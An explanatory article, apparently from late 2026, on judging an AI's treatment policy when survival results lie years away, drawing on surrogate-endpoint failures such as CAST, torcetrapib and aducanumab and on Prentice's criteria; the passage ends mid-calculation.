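# Verifying superhuman AI decisions when the true outcome is delayed or seen only through a proxy

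## What does it mean to judge an AI's decision by a proxy?

A proxy is a measurement that people use in place of the result they care about, usually because that result comes late or is hard to observe. For example, doctors judge drugs by laboratory values, and schools judge teaching by test scores. People rely more on proxies when an AI makes better decisions than any person, because nobody can check its choices by thinking them through.

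Suppose an AI picks the treatment for each cancer patient at a hospital, and the doctors cannot explain its picks. A protein in the blood usually rises as the disease advances. Within eight weeks of the AI's arrival, the protein has returned to normal in more patients than before. The hospital won't know for about ten years whether those patients live longer, but it has to decide long before then whether to keep the AI, extend it to other wards or switch it off.

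Survival is the true outcome here, the result people care about, and the blood protein is the proxy. In a clinical trial, such a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines it as a stand-in for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Researchers expect the surrogate to predict the benefit to patients, based on other evidence. The glossary grades surrogates by how much of that evidence exists, from "candidate" through "reasonably likely" to "validated", so the term alone doesn't indicate how well a measurement predicts the benefit.

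Proxies are attractive mostly because they save time. The *Protocol for the development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*, a plan for new reporting standards in trials, lists shorter follow-up, smaller samples and lower cost as the gains. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one type of early breast cancer, about six years passed before 20 per cent of patients had relapsed or died, and about thirteen before 20 per cent had died. A trial that counts relapses can therefore finish in roughly half the time. But relapse is already close to death. Discussing a similar case in colon cancer, the statistician Thomas Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). A blood test at eight weeks saves far more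 time than waiting for a relapse at six years, but much more can happen between the test and the death.

### Judging a policy rather than a single decision

Even when the outcome of a single decision is known, it is weak evidence of how good the decision was, because it depends partly on luck. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes an insurer's system that sorts claims into routine ones and ones that need a specialist. A claim that looked routine on all the available evidence may still turn into an expensive lawsuit, and a badly handled claim may settle quietly.

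Luck averages out over many cases, so we should judge the policy, which is the rule that picks an action for each case. The rule may be inside an AI, and the doctors' habits are a policy too. To compare the two, the hospital can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether the AI or the doctors choose each patient's treatment. Randomisation balances the two groups on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, so later differences between the groups are effects of the policies. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the statistics of surrogates, starts from this point. The average difference in a measurement between the groups is called the treatment effect on that measurement.

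In an invented example, the AI chooses treatments for 500 patients and the doctors choose for another 500. After eight weeks, the protein is normal in 60 per cent of the AI's patients and 45 per cent of the doctors'. The treatment effect on the proxy is 15 percentage points, and apart from sampling error, the AI's choices caused it. The treatment effect on the true outcome is the difference in ten-year survival between the same two groups, which nobody knows yet.

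### Correlation and effect

A correlation between the proxy and the true outcome isn't enough to fill in the missing number, because what a rise in the proxy means for the outcome depends on what caused the rise. For example, imagine two towns where shoe ownership predicts fitness quite well, because people who own running shoes can generally run further than people who don't. If one town posts a free pair to every household, ownership will rise to 100 per cent but hardly anyone will get fitter. If the other starts a running club, the members will buy shoes and also train, so ownership and fitness will rise together.

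The hospital's version of the mistake looks more reasonable. Suppose that among past patients, 70 per cent of those whose protein returned to normal lived ten years, against 40 per cent of the others. The AI has moved an extra 15 per cent of patients into the better group. Multiplying 0.15 by the 30-point gap suggests that the AI saves 4.5 additional patients in every hundred. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that patients whose protein returned to normal because of the AI's treatment have the same prospects as past patients whose protein returned to normal for any reason.

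That assumption can fail when a third factor drives both measurements. Past patients with a normal protein may have had slower tumours, and would have lived longer under any treatment. As Buyse and colleagues explain, low-risk patients tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival, which produces a correlation even when a treatment's effects on the two are unrelated. Analysts can adjust only for the risk factors they know about. Fleming gave the example of HIV in pregnancy, where mothers with a higher count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, pass the virus to their babies less often. He reported that raising the count with the drug interleukin-2 did not affect transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus passes.

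A treatment may also affect survival in ways the proxy doesn't capture. If the AI favours a drug that lowers the protein but damages the heart, and the damage kills six in every hundred patients who would otherwise have lived the ten years, the expected gain of 4.5 becomes a loss of 1.5. The proxy can miss benefits too. Researchers nearly tested gamma-interferon in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, by measuring its effect on the killing of bacteria, but they ran a twelve-month trial on actual infections instead. According to Fleming, the drug cut infections by 70 per cent but had no effect on bacterial killing, so the researchers would have discarded it if they had measured only the proxy.

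Doctors also act on the reading, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important complication. A doctor who sees that a patient's protein is still high may switch to a stronger drug. If the stronger drug works, the patients who did worse on the proxy catch up on survival, and the early difference between the policies disappears, even if the proxy lies on the causal path.

A proxy can predict how a patient will fare without showing which treatment works better. Some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery have no tumour left by the time the surgeon operates. In an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, which Buyse and colleagues discuss, those patients had less than half the rate of relapse, progression or death of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44), which makes tumour clearance an excellent predictor for an individual patient. But when the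 analysts compared treatments across the trials, the effect on tumour clearance accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect on relapse, progression or death. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve trials of rather different treatments, but even the upper end of its confidence interval, 25 per cent, would be a poor basis for choosing between treatments.

### Three ways to accept a decision

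The proxy's uncertainty raises the question of whether the hospital needs it. People accept an expert's decision because they can follow the reasons, can check the decision directly, or have seen how such decisions turn out.

A second doctor normally reviews a first doctor's decision by following the reasons for it. The second doctor doesn't have to be better than the first, only good enough to see whether the argument holds. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue for a related reason that dependence on human experts is acceptable, because someone in the community has the understanding and others can question that person. With the hospital's AI, nobody has that understanding. The AI could produce a fluent explanation, but Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, warns that "fluency is not transparency", since prose can make an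 argument persuasive without making it valid.

Counting how often the AI agrees with senior doctors doesn't help much either. Helzner points out that the doctors' labels are expensive and that another expert might have labelled the same case differently. Another problem arises if the AI is the better decision-maker, because every case that it gets right and the doctors get wrong is counted as an error by the AI.

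Direct checking doesn't require understanding, and mathematics is the clearest example. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the steps before it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results from an internal model, many with proofs written for the checker Lean. Heidari and Mohseni note that a checker can establish that such a proof is correct without any human understanding it. A mathematician who doubts the AI can run the checker to settle whether the conclusion follows from the premises, though other doubts may remain.

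Formal verification is harder to apply to medicine because of the premises it would need. Park describes what happened after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, but one of the teams that then formalized it in Lean had to assume the two deepest results it relied on without proving them there. Mathematicians could accept this because those results have been proved elsewhere. A formal argument that the AI's treatment will lengthen a patient's life would need a premise such as "lowering this protein with this drug delays death", which is the claim in dispute and has no proof in any library.

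Helzner proposes a different kind of check, which tests whether a system's choices respond consistently to probabilities and to the value of the consequences, as a stated theory of rational choice requires. This check can detect inconsistent choices before any outcome arrives. It doesn't show whether the system's beliefs about the drug are true, because an AI that overrates one drug for every patient may still choose consistently.

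The remaining option is to observe results, which medicine has always relied on heavily. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would label such a treatment "verified" but not yet "understood", and they see no objection to using it while researchers look for the explanation. The results that would verify the hospital AI's policy are ten years away, so its decisions are neither understood nor yet verified on survival, and the proxy is the only result available so far.

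### Opaque reasons and unfamiliar actions

There are two situations in which the doctors cannot explain the AI's decision, and they call for different evidence. In one, the AI gives a patient a standard drug at a standard dose, but the doctors cannot see why it chose that drug over another. Thousands of earlier patients have taken the drug, and past trials may show how it affects both the protein and survival. The hospital can use that record without knowing anything about the AI's reasoning.

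In the other situation, the AI prescribes something nobody has given before, perhaps a new molecule or a combination of six drugs on an odd schedule. Any evidence linking the protein to survival comes from other treatments, so the hospital has to assume that the link holds for the new one. Fleming called this step "bridging". He illustrated it with torcetrapib, which improved patients' cholesterol readings, as the successful statins had, but whose trial ended early with more deaths among patients taking the drug. Buyse and colleagues explain that a drug with a new mechanism may affect survival quite differently from older drugs, both through the surrogate and by other routes.

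Torcetrapib's rationale was easy to understand, but the drug was unfamiliar and it failed. Doctors can still use lithium, a familiar drug, even though no one can fully explain why it works. An action's unfamiliarity undermines a proxy more than its opacity does, although most of the worry about AI in medicine is about opacity.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart. An AI that uses only standard drugs may give them to patients whom no doctor would have considered, and then the patients in the old trials differ from the ones it treats. A policy can therefore be new even if each of its actions is old. For each decision, the hospital should ask how much past evidence covers that action for that kind of patient. The answer will vary a good deal, even within one ward.

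### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

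Slow feedback probably contributes to that gap. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The ten-year wait for survival results prevents the hospital from judging its AI and developers from training one on those results. Skill at proofs is therefore weak evidence of skill at prolonging life, and the hospital cannot rely on the AI's record elsewhere to establish its superiority.

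The wait may also come to matter more. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the common reply to hopes of rapid cures, that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They accept that trials are a bottleneck and ask whether testing can become faster. Relying on proxies is one of the oldest ways to speed it up, and the case for using them will seem stronger as AI produces more candidate treatments and policies. Some proxies have proved reliable, but trusting others has led to deaths, so the hospital needs to know which kind it has and what evidence would justify believing that a better proxy score means better decisions.

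## How have convincing proxies misled doctors and regulators?

The best-known failure of a proxy concerns drugs that steady the heartbeat. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. Patients may not feel these beats, but survivors with frequent extra beats have a higher death rate than other survivors. In the 1980s doctors prescribed new drugs, including encainide and flecainide, that suppressed extra beats very well, because they believed that suppressing the beats would prevent sudden death.

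### Why suppressing extra beats looked sound

Doctors had a mechanism to support this belief as well as a correlation, because extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's electrical activity becomes chaotic and it stops pumping. They had also checked whether a weak heart explained both the extra beats and the deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that frequent extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so they were not just a sign of a weak heart. Doctors therefore had a better case for this proxy than the hospital in the earlier example has for its blood protein.

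Doctors lacked evidence that drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities helped heart attack patients live longer. When researchers first systematically reviewed the trials in 1983, they found no sign that the drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* (2011).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless approved drugs because they suppressed extra beats. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction of how this happened. The FDA and the drug companies organised a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats, which was cheaper. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth led the panel with company support, chose mostly speakers who favoured the cheaper measure, and cut off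 critical discussion. Several FDA members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit, but the agency accepted the panel's conclusion. Leefmann assumes Holman's history is right without testing it, so the account of Morganroth's conduct depends on Holman. The disagreement among experts is easier to confirm, because Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had written that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed.

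Doctors then prescribed encainide and flecainide more widely than the FDA had approved. The approval covered life-threatening rhythms, and milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. According to Maloney, the drugs also became extremely popular for suppressing harmless-looking extra beats, helped by advertisements that played down their known tendency to cause rhythm problems. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two.

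### The trial that counted deaths

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body, decided to test the theory, starting with a pilot study in 1982 that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. The pilot was meant to find drugs that suppressed the beats and to show that a larger trial was feasible, but was not designed to detect a difference in deaths. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) started enrolling patients in 1987.

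Some cardiologists thought a placebo group was unethical. Van De Graaff (2009) writes in *Assumptions and the CAST Trial* that prominent members of the profession called it malpractice to withhold the drugs from these patients. He was a medical student when the results came out, so his account is second-hand, and there is little other evidence that the objection came close to stopping the trial. Still, the objection shows how trust in a proxy can keep it from being tested, because doctors who believe a treatment saves lives see random assignment to a placebo as neglect.

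Patients could enter CAST if they had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder, and felt few or no symptoms from them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's summary, describes an unusual step before randomisation. Each patient first took a study drug openly, and the investigators kept only those who tolerated it and whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage. The investigators then randomly assigned them to continue on the drug or receive a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

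This design favoured the drugs, because they had already suppressed the beats, which were the proxy, in every patient who entered the comparison. Nobody could then blame a bad result on a failure to suppress them.

A safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989 and was surprised by the results. *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The deaths by cause were as follows.

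| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs therefore killed about one extra patient for every 21 who took them for ten months. Much of the excess deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which doctors were trying to prevent. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm.

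A third drug, moricizine, showed no significant excess of deaths in 1989, but Maloney warned against reading this as proof that the drug was safe. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine alone and, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, tried to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that phase early too, because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

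Earlier studies had not prepared doctors for this harm. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found it especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a disturbed rhythm. According to *Testing Treatments*, some trials had suggested that drugs of this kind were lethal, but companies had withheld the results for commercial reasons.

### How many people died?

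The drugs' harm to patients in the trial is well established, but the number of deaths nationwide is not. Testing Treatments cites an estimate of tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States at the peak of the drugs' use. If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk found in CAST, 4.8 deaths per hundred, the drugs would have killed about 9,700 people over ten months. Many users had other heart conditions and perhaps a lower risk, so encainide and flecainide alone probably don't account for the full estimate, which may also include deaths from older drugs used for the same purpose.

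*Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) disputes even the lower range. It compares drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease, which fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, even when sales peaked. The analysis rules out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year, assuming the death rate would otherwise have followed a straight line. But it also shows that total sales of this broad type of drug did not grow when the new ones arrived, so the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would not have changed the national rate, however many people the whole group was killing.

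*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also applied CAST's finding of harm too broadly, coming to avoid flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. CAST measured that harm in heart-attack survivors, so extending the finding to other patients needs justification, just as extending a finding of benefit would.

### Why a better proxy can go with a worse outcome

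Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified the causes of proxy failures in a 1996 article, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. DeMets reproduces their diagram in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. In the simplest case, the proxy is not on the causal path to the outcome. For example, the CD4 count is not part of the process by which a mother passes HIV to her baby.

A proxy on the causal path can still mislead if the disease harms people by several routes. A drug may block only the route that runs through the proxy, in which case the proxy overstates the benefit. The drug may also have effects unrelated to the disease, such as damage to another organ, that the proxy does not measure. Fleming and DeMets note that a proxy can also miss a benefit when the drug helps by a different route. Gamma-interferon, for example, prevented infections without changing the proxy, bacterial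 killing.

These causes have different effects on patients. If a proxy is not on the causal path to the outcome, or is on only one of several paths, the drug should do nothing or help less than hoped. Neither fault alone can make treated patients die faster than untreated ones, so extra deaths imply a harm that the proxy didn't reflect.

CAST is therefore a case of hidden harm. Maloney describes two ways such a drug could kill: it may turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation more likely when part of the heart is short of blood. The second would fit the deaths from new heart attacks among patients on the drugs, though he cautioned in 1989 that the data did not establish the cause. The extra beats may also not have caused the deaths that suppressing them was meant to prevent. Beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, improved survival after a heart attack, and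 this apparently did not depend on suppressing the beats. CAST cannot show whether the beats caused deaths, because the drugs' larger harm would have hidden any benefit from suppression.

### Torcetrapib and the wrong kind of reassurance

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer compared torcetrapib plus a statin with a statin alone in ILLUMINATE, a randomised trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. After a year, the drug looked excellent on both cholesterol measures, with HDL in the torcetrapib group up 72 per cent from the start of the trial and LDL, the harmful kind, down 25 per cent.

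But 93 people died in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the comparison group, and major cardiovascular events were about 25 per cent more frequent with torcetrapib. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 and abandoned the drug. No regulator had approved it, so the main party to act on the proxy was Pfizer, which had invested heavily because of the cholesterol readings. Because Pfizer counted deaths before selling the drug, the mistake did not spread to ordinary medical practice the way it had with encainide and flecainide.

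*Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to effects unrelated to cholesterol. The drug raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. That is a hidden harm in Fleming and DeMets's sense. If this explanation is right, raising HDL could still be a good idea, and the problem could be limited to the other effects of Pfizer's drug.

Related drugs weakened that defence. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* notes that evacetrapib and dalcetrapib, which act on the same protein, did no comparable harm in large trials but did not work either. This suggests that HDL has little causal effect on heart disease, at least when a drug raises it in this way. A fourth drug, anacetrapib, reduced coronary events by about 9 per cent in a trial of some 30,000 people, but it also lowered harmful cholesterol, which more likely explains the gain. It seems that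 torcetrapib's action on its target did little good and that a separate side effect killed patients.

The same proteomics study measured a large panel of blood proteins from ILLUMINATE and found changes in immunity, inflammation and hormones that might have warned the investigators early. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* later used genetic evidence to narrow the list of changed proteins to 17 through which the drug may have caused harm, and concluded that many more had changed only as a result of the drug's side effects. Both analyses came after torcetrapib was known to be dangerous. An investigator in 2005 would have faced the same long list of changes without knowing which, if any, mattered.

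### Two cancer drugs that delayed progression

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies. Two drugs show how this proxy can mislead, although it looks safer than a blood test because it measures the disease itself and counts deaths.

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed a tumour. In a trial called E2100, 722 women with advanced breast cancer received the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, with or without bevacizumab. The median time to progression or death was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 months without it. The median time to death from any cause was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

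The FDA's advisers voted five to four against approving bevacizumab for breast cancer. The agency overruled them in February 2008 and granted accelerated approval, on condition that further trials confirm a benefit. This US route is for drugs whose effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy. They found much smaller delays in progression, roughly one to three months, and no clear gain in survival. The drug also caused high blood pressure, bleeding and, in a few patients, holes in the bowel. In November 2011 the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer. European regulators looked at much the same evidence and kept the combination with paclitaxel, so the dispute was partly about how much a delay in progression is worth if patients don't live longer.

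Bevacizumab fits the pattern in which the proxy lies on only one of several paths to the outcome, though less neatly than CAST fits its own category. Tumour growth is plainly on the path to death. Plausibly, the drug slowed growth for a while, the cancer then spread in other ways, and side effects offset part of the remaining benefit. The 1996 scheme does not cover another failure in this case, which is that the large effect on the proxy in E2100 did not recur. The FDA had to worry about whether progression predicted survival and whether one trial had measured progression correctly.

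Some oncologists would add that survival is a hard test for such a drug, because women in the comparison group went on to other treatments after their cancer progressed. Those treatments could have hidden a real benefit. Even if they did, the prediction of longer survival still failed, and a proxy that predicts longer survival only without later treatments is not much use to patients who will receive them.

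Venetoclax gave a more alarming result. The drug blocks BCL-2, a protein that helps some cancer cells survive, and it already worked against certain leukaemias. The BELLINI trial tested it in 291 patients whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had returned or resisted treatment. All of them received two standard drugs, and 194 also received venetoclax while the other 97 received a placebo. Venetoclax nearly doubled median progression-free survival, from 11.5 to 22.4 months. More patients on venetoclax also responded to treatment, and more had no cancer cells detectable by a sensitive test.

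When the FDA warned doctors about the trial in March 2019, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21 per cent), against 11 of the 97 on placebo (11 per cent). Progression-free survival had improved despite these deaths because it counts progressions and deaths together. If a drug prevents thirty progressions and causes ten deaths, the total falls by twenty and the drug looks successful.

Infections killed eight patients during treatment with venetoclax and none on placebo, so this is mainly a case of hidden harm. The hazard ratio for death was about 2.0 at first but fell to about 1.2 with nearly four years of follow-up, with a margin of error that included no difference. Even so, doubling the time to progression had not lengthened lives. No regulator approved venetoclax for myeloma on these results, and the FDA halted enrolment in other myeloma trials of the drug while it reviewed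 the deaths. But doctors might have acted on the proxy, because they could already prescribe venetoclax, which was on sale for leukaemia.

The drug's effect also varied between patients. In about 35 people whose cancer cells had a particular exchange between chromosomes 11 and 14, venetoclax delayed progression far longer, and the excess deaths did not appear. But the group was small, and a later trial restricted to such patients did not show a clear delay in progression. A policy that chose patients well might still benefit them with a drug that harms the average patient, but the evidence for that choice has to come from outcomes in the chosen group.

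### Aducanumab and the dispute over amyloid

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid forms plaques between brain cells. People with rare mutations that increase amyloid develop the disease early, which is the best reason to think amyloid helps cause it. Biogen's antibody aducanumab removes the plaques, and the company hoped this would slow the loss of memory and independence.

Biogen ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each and 18 months of treatment. It stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 2 per cent more in ENGAGE. Yet anyone who saw only the brain scans would have expected patients in both trials to benefit, because the high dose had removed 71 per cent of the plaque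 in EMERGE and 59 per cent in ENGAGE.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the EMERGE trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway through its accelerated pathway, because it judged that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. The advisers had not considered that basis for approval, and three of them resigned. Medicare, the US insurer for older people, then restricted payment largely to patients in trials, and European regulators refused to approve the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab, and it ended the trial meant to confirm the benefit.

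The case for amyloid has since improved, and in 2026 it rests mainly on two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab. Lecanemab's main trial, Clarity AD, followed 1,795 people with early disease for 18 months. Those on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily function, 27 per cent less than the 1.66 points on placebo. In donanemab's trial of 1,736 people, those on the drug worsened about 29 per cent less on the same scale. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024, basing both decisions on clinical decline rather than on plaque alone.

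Supporters also point out that donanemab helped more in people with less tau, another protein that accumulates as the disease advances, as one would expect if amyloid matters most at the start. They argue, too, that the benefit may grow. In 2025 the makers reported that treated patients were ahead by about 1.2 points after three years on donanemab and about 1.75 after four years on lecanemab. However, the randomised evidence for a benefit covers only 18 months. The longer comparisons used patients from separate observational studies, who may differ in many ways from people who join a drug trial and stay in it for years.

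Critics accept that the drugs slow decline on average but doubt that patients would notice. The gap of 0.45 points is well below the one or two points that clinicians often treat as a meaningful change. Defenders reply that this threshold describes a change in one person and shouldn't be applied to an average difference between groups. They prefer to express the result as a delay of roughly five months over the 18 months of treatment. Scans also showed brain swelling, a side effect of the drugs, in about 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent on donanemab. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but the investigators linked three deaths to donanemab.

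In two trials with almost 2,000 people in total, another antibody, gantenerumab, lowered amyloid by about as much as lecanemab had. But the difference in decline was only 0.31 points in one trial and 0.19 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. The results may all be compatible with a true benefit of a few tenths of a point that some trials detected and others missed.

On this evidence, amyloid probably contributes to the disease, but so do other processes. Clearing it slows the disease by perhaps a quarter, and plaque measurements don't detect the harm from the brain swelling. The evidence partly supports the FDA's guess about the direction of the effect, but not its approval of aducanumab, because doctors needed to know whether the benefit was large enough to justify the risk, and they couldn't determine that from the amount of plaque removed.

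### Are the famous failures a biased sample?

A defender of proxies could object that these cases are famous because they went wrong, while a blood test that predicted survival correctly gets little attention. Warnings against proxies often rest on such failures. Healthy Skepticism's *International News*, for example, cites encainide, flecainide and many other cases of failed surrogates when it advises against starting a treatment on surrogate results alone. But a list of failures isn't enough to work out how often proxies fail.

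The objection is right that such failures are rare, but they still refute a common form of argument. Doctors in the 1980s had a strong correlation, a believable mechanism and drugs that moved the proxy as intended. CAST is a clear counterexample and, however unusual it may be, it is sufficient to show that those three things are not enough to establish a benefit.

Selection can also hide failures. We know about encainide only because a public institute paid for a trial that counted deaths. If nobody runs such a trial, a harmful drug stays on the market and is never counted as a failure. Companies can also abandon useful treatments, because they usually drop a drug that doesn't improve the proxy. DeMets describes a trial of strict blood-sugar control in 1,441 diabetic patients, in which tiny swellings in the vessels of the eye at first seemed to get worse. The investigators continued for an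 average of six years and found that strict control clearly reduced damage to sight. If they had trusted the early sign, they might have abandoned one of the more important advances in diabetes treatment.

A fair count would therefore start with a complete list of decisions made on a proxy, compiled without regard to how they turned out. It would include treatments that people rejected because the proxy did not improve, and decisions that nobody followed up, which can change the answer a great deal. Suppose regulators accept 100 drugs on a proxy, researchers check whether 30 of them improve survival, and 6 of the 30 turn out to be useless or harmful. The failure rate is 20 per cent among the drugs they checked. Among all 100, it could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if every unchecked drug works, to 76 per cent, if none does.

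The count would need a definition of failure fixed in advance. Torcetrapib killed people, bevacizumab did not clearly lengthen lives, and lecanemab gives a benefit whose value is in dispute, so counting all three simply as failures would mix very different errors. Related drugs also shouldn't count as independent cases. If ten similar drugs lower blood pressure and prevent strokes, this is good evidence about drugs of that type, but it isn't ten separate confirmations that blood pressure is a reliable proxy for any treatment.

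Trials that measure the true outcome can also be wrong. DeMets describes vesnarinone, a heart-failure drug whose 60-milligram dose had no effect on symptoms or exercise tolerance. In the first trial, 13 of 239 patients on that dose died, against 33 of 238 on placebo, so the drug appeared to sharply reduce deaths. Based on that trial alone, exercise tolerance would have looked like a proxy that missed a life-saving drug. But a second trial, with 3,833 patients, found more deaths on the same dose than on placebo.

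## What did Prentice require of a surrogate endpoint?

In April 1989, the month in which CAST's safety board saw the excess deaths, the statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter requirement for surrogates.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, based his definition of a surrogate on its use in comparing treatments. He required that a test of "no difference between the treatments" on the surrogate also be a valid test of no difference in the true outcome, such as survival. Two treatments must therefore differ on the true outcome if they differ on the surrogate, and only then. Earlier definitions mostly required a surrogate to correlate well with the true outcome.

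A measurement is a surrogate in this sense only for a particular set of treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. He doubted that any measurement could replace the true outcome for every treatment.

The definition covers only whether there is an effect. Prentice considered also requiring information about the effect's size, but judged that a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) also separates testing for an effect from estimating its size. The hospital in the earlier example needs an estimate, because a tiny gain in survival might not justify the AI's side effects.

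### The criteria in symbols

Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. In the hospital, T is 1 if the AI chose the patient's treatment and 0 if the doctors did, S is 1 if the blood protein was normal at eight weeks, and Y is 1 if the patient lived ten years. The expression P(Y | S) is the probability of each outcome among patients with a given surrogate value. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, give the usual list of four conditions, which in this notation are:

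- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | T) ≠ P(S).
- The treatment affects the true outcome: P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome does not depend on the treatment: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The last condition is Prentice's main criterion. He wrote it for survival times, where it is even stricter because patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate at every moment of follow-up, whichever treatment they receive.

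A short calculation shows why the criterion matters. Survival in either group is an average over patients with normal and abnormal protein:

P(Y=1 | T) = P(Y=1 | S=1, T) × P(S=1 | T) + P(Y=1 | S=0, T) × P(S=0 | T)

If the main criterion holds, the two survival probabilities on the right are the same for the AI's patients and the doctors'. Call them p₁ for patients with normal protein and p₀ for the others. Subtracting the doctors' group from the AI's then gives:

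effect on Y = (p₁ − p₀) × effect on S

The hospital used this multiplication earlier to predict 4.5 extra survivors per hundred, and it had to assume the main criterion to do so. The criterion fails for the drug that damaged the heart. If the six deaths per hundred it causes are spread evenly, 64 per cent of the AI's patients with normal protein survive, compared with 70 per cent of the doctors'. Among patients with abnormal protein, the figures are 34 and 40 per cent.

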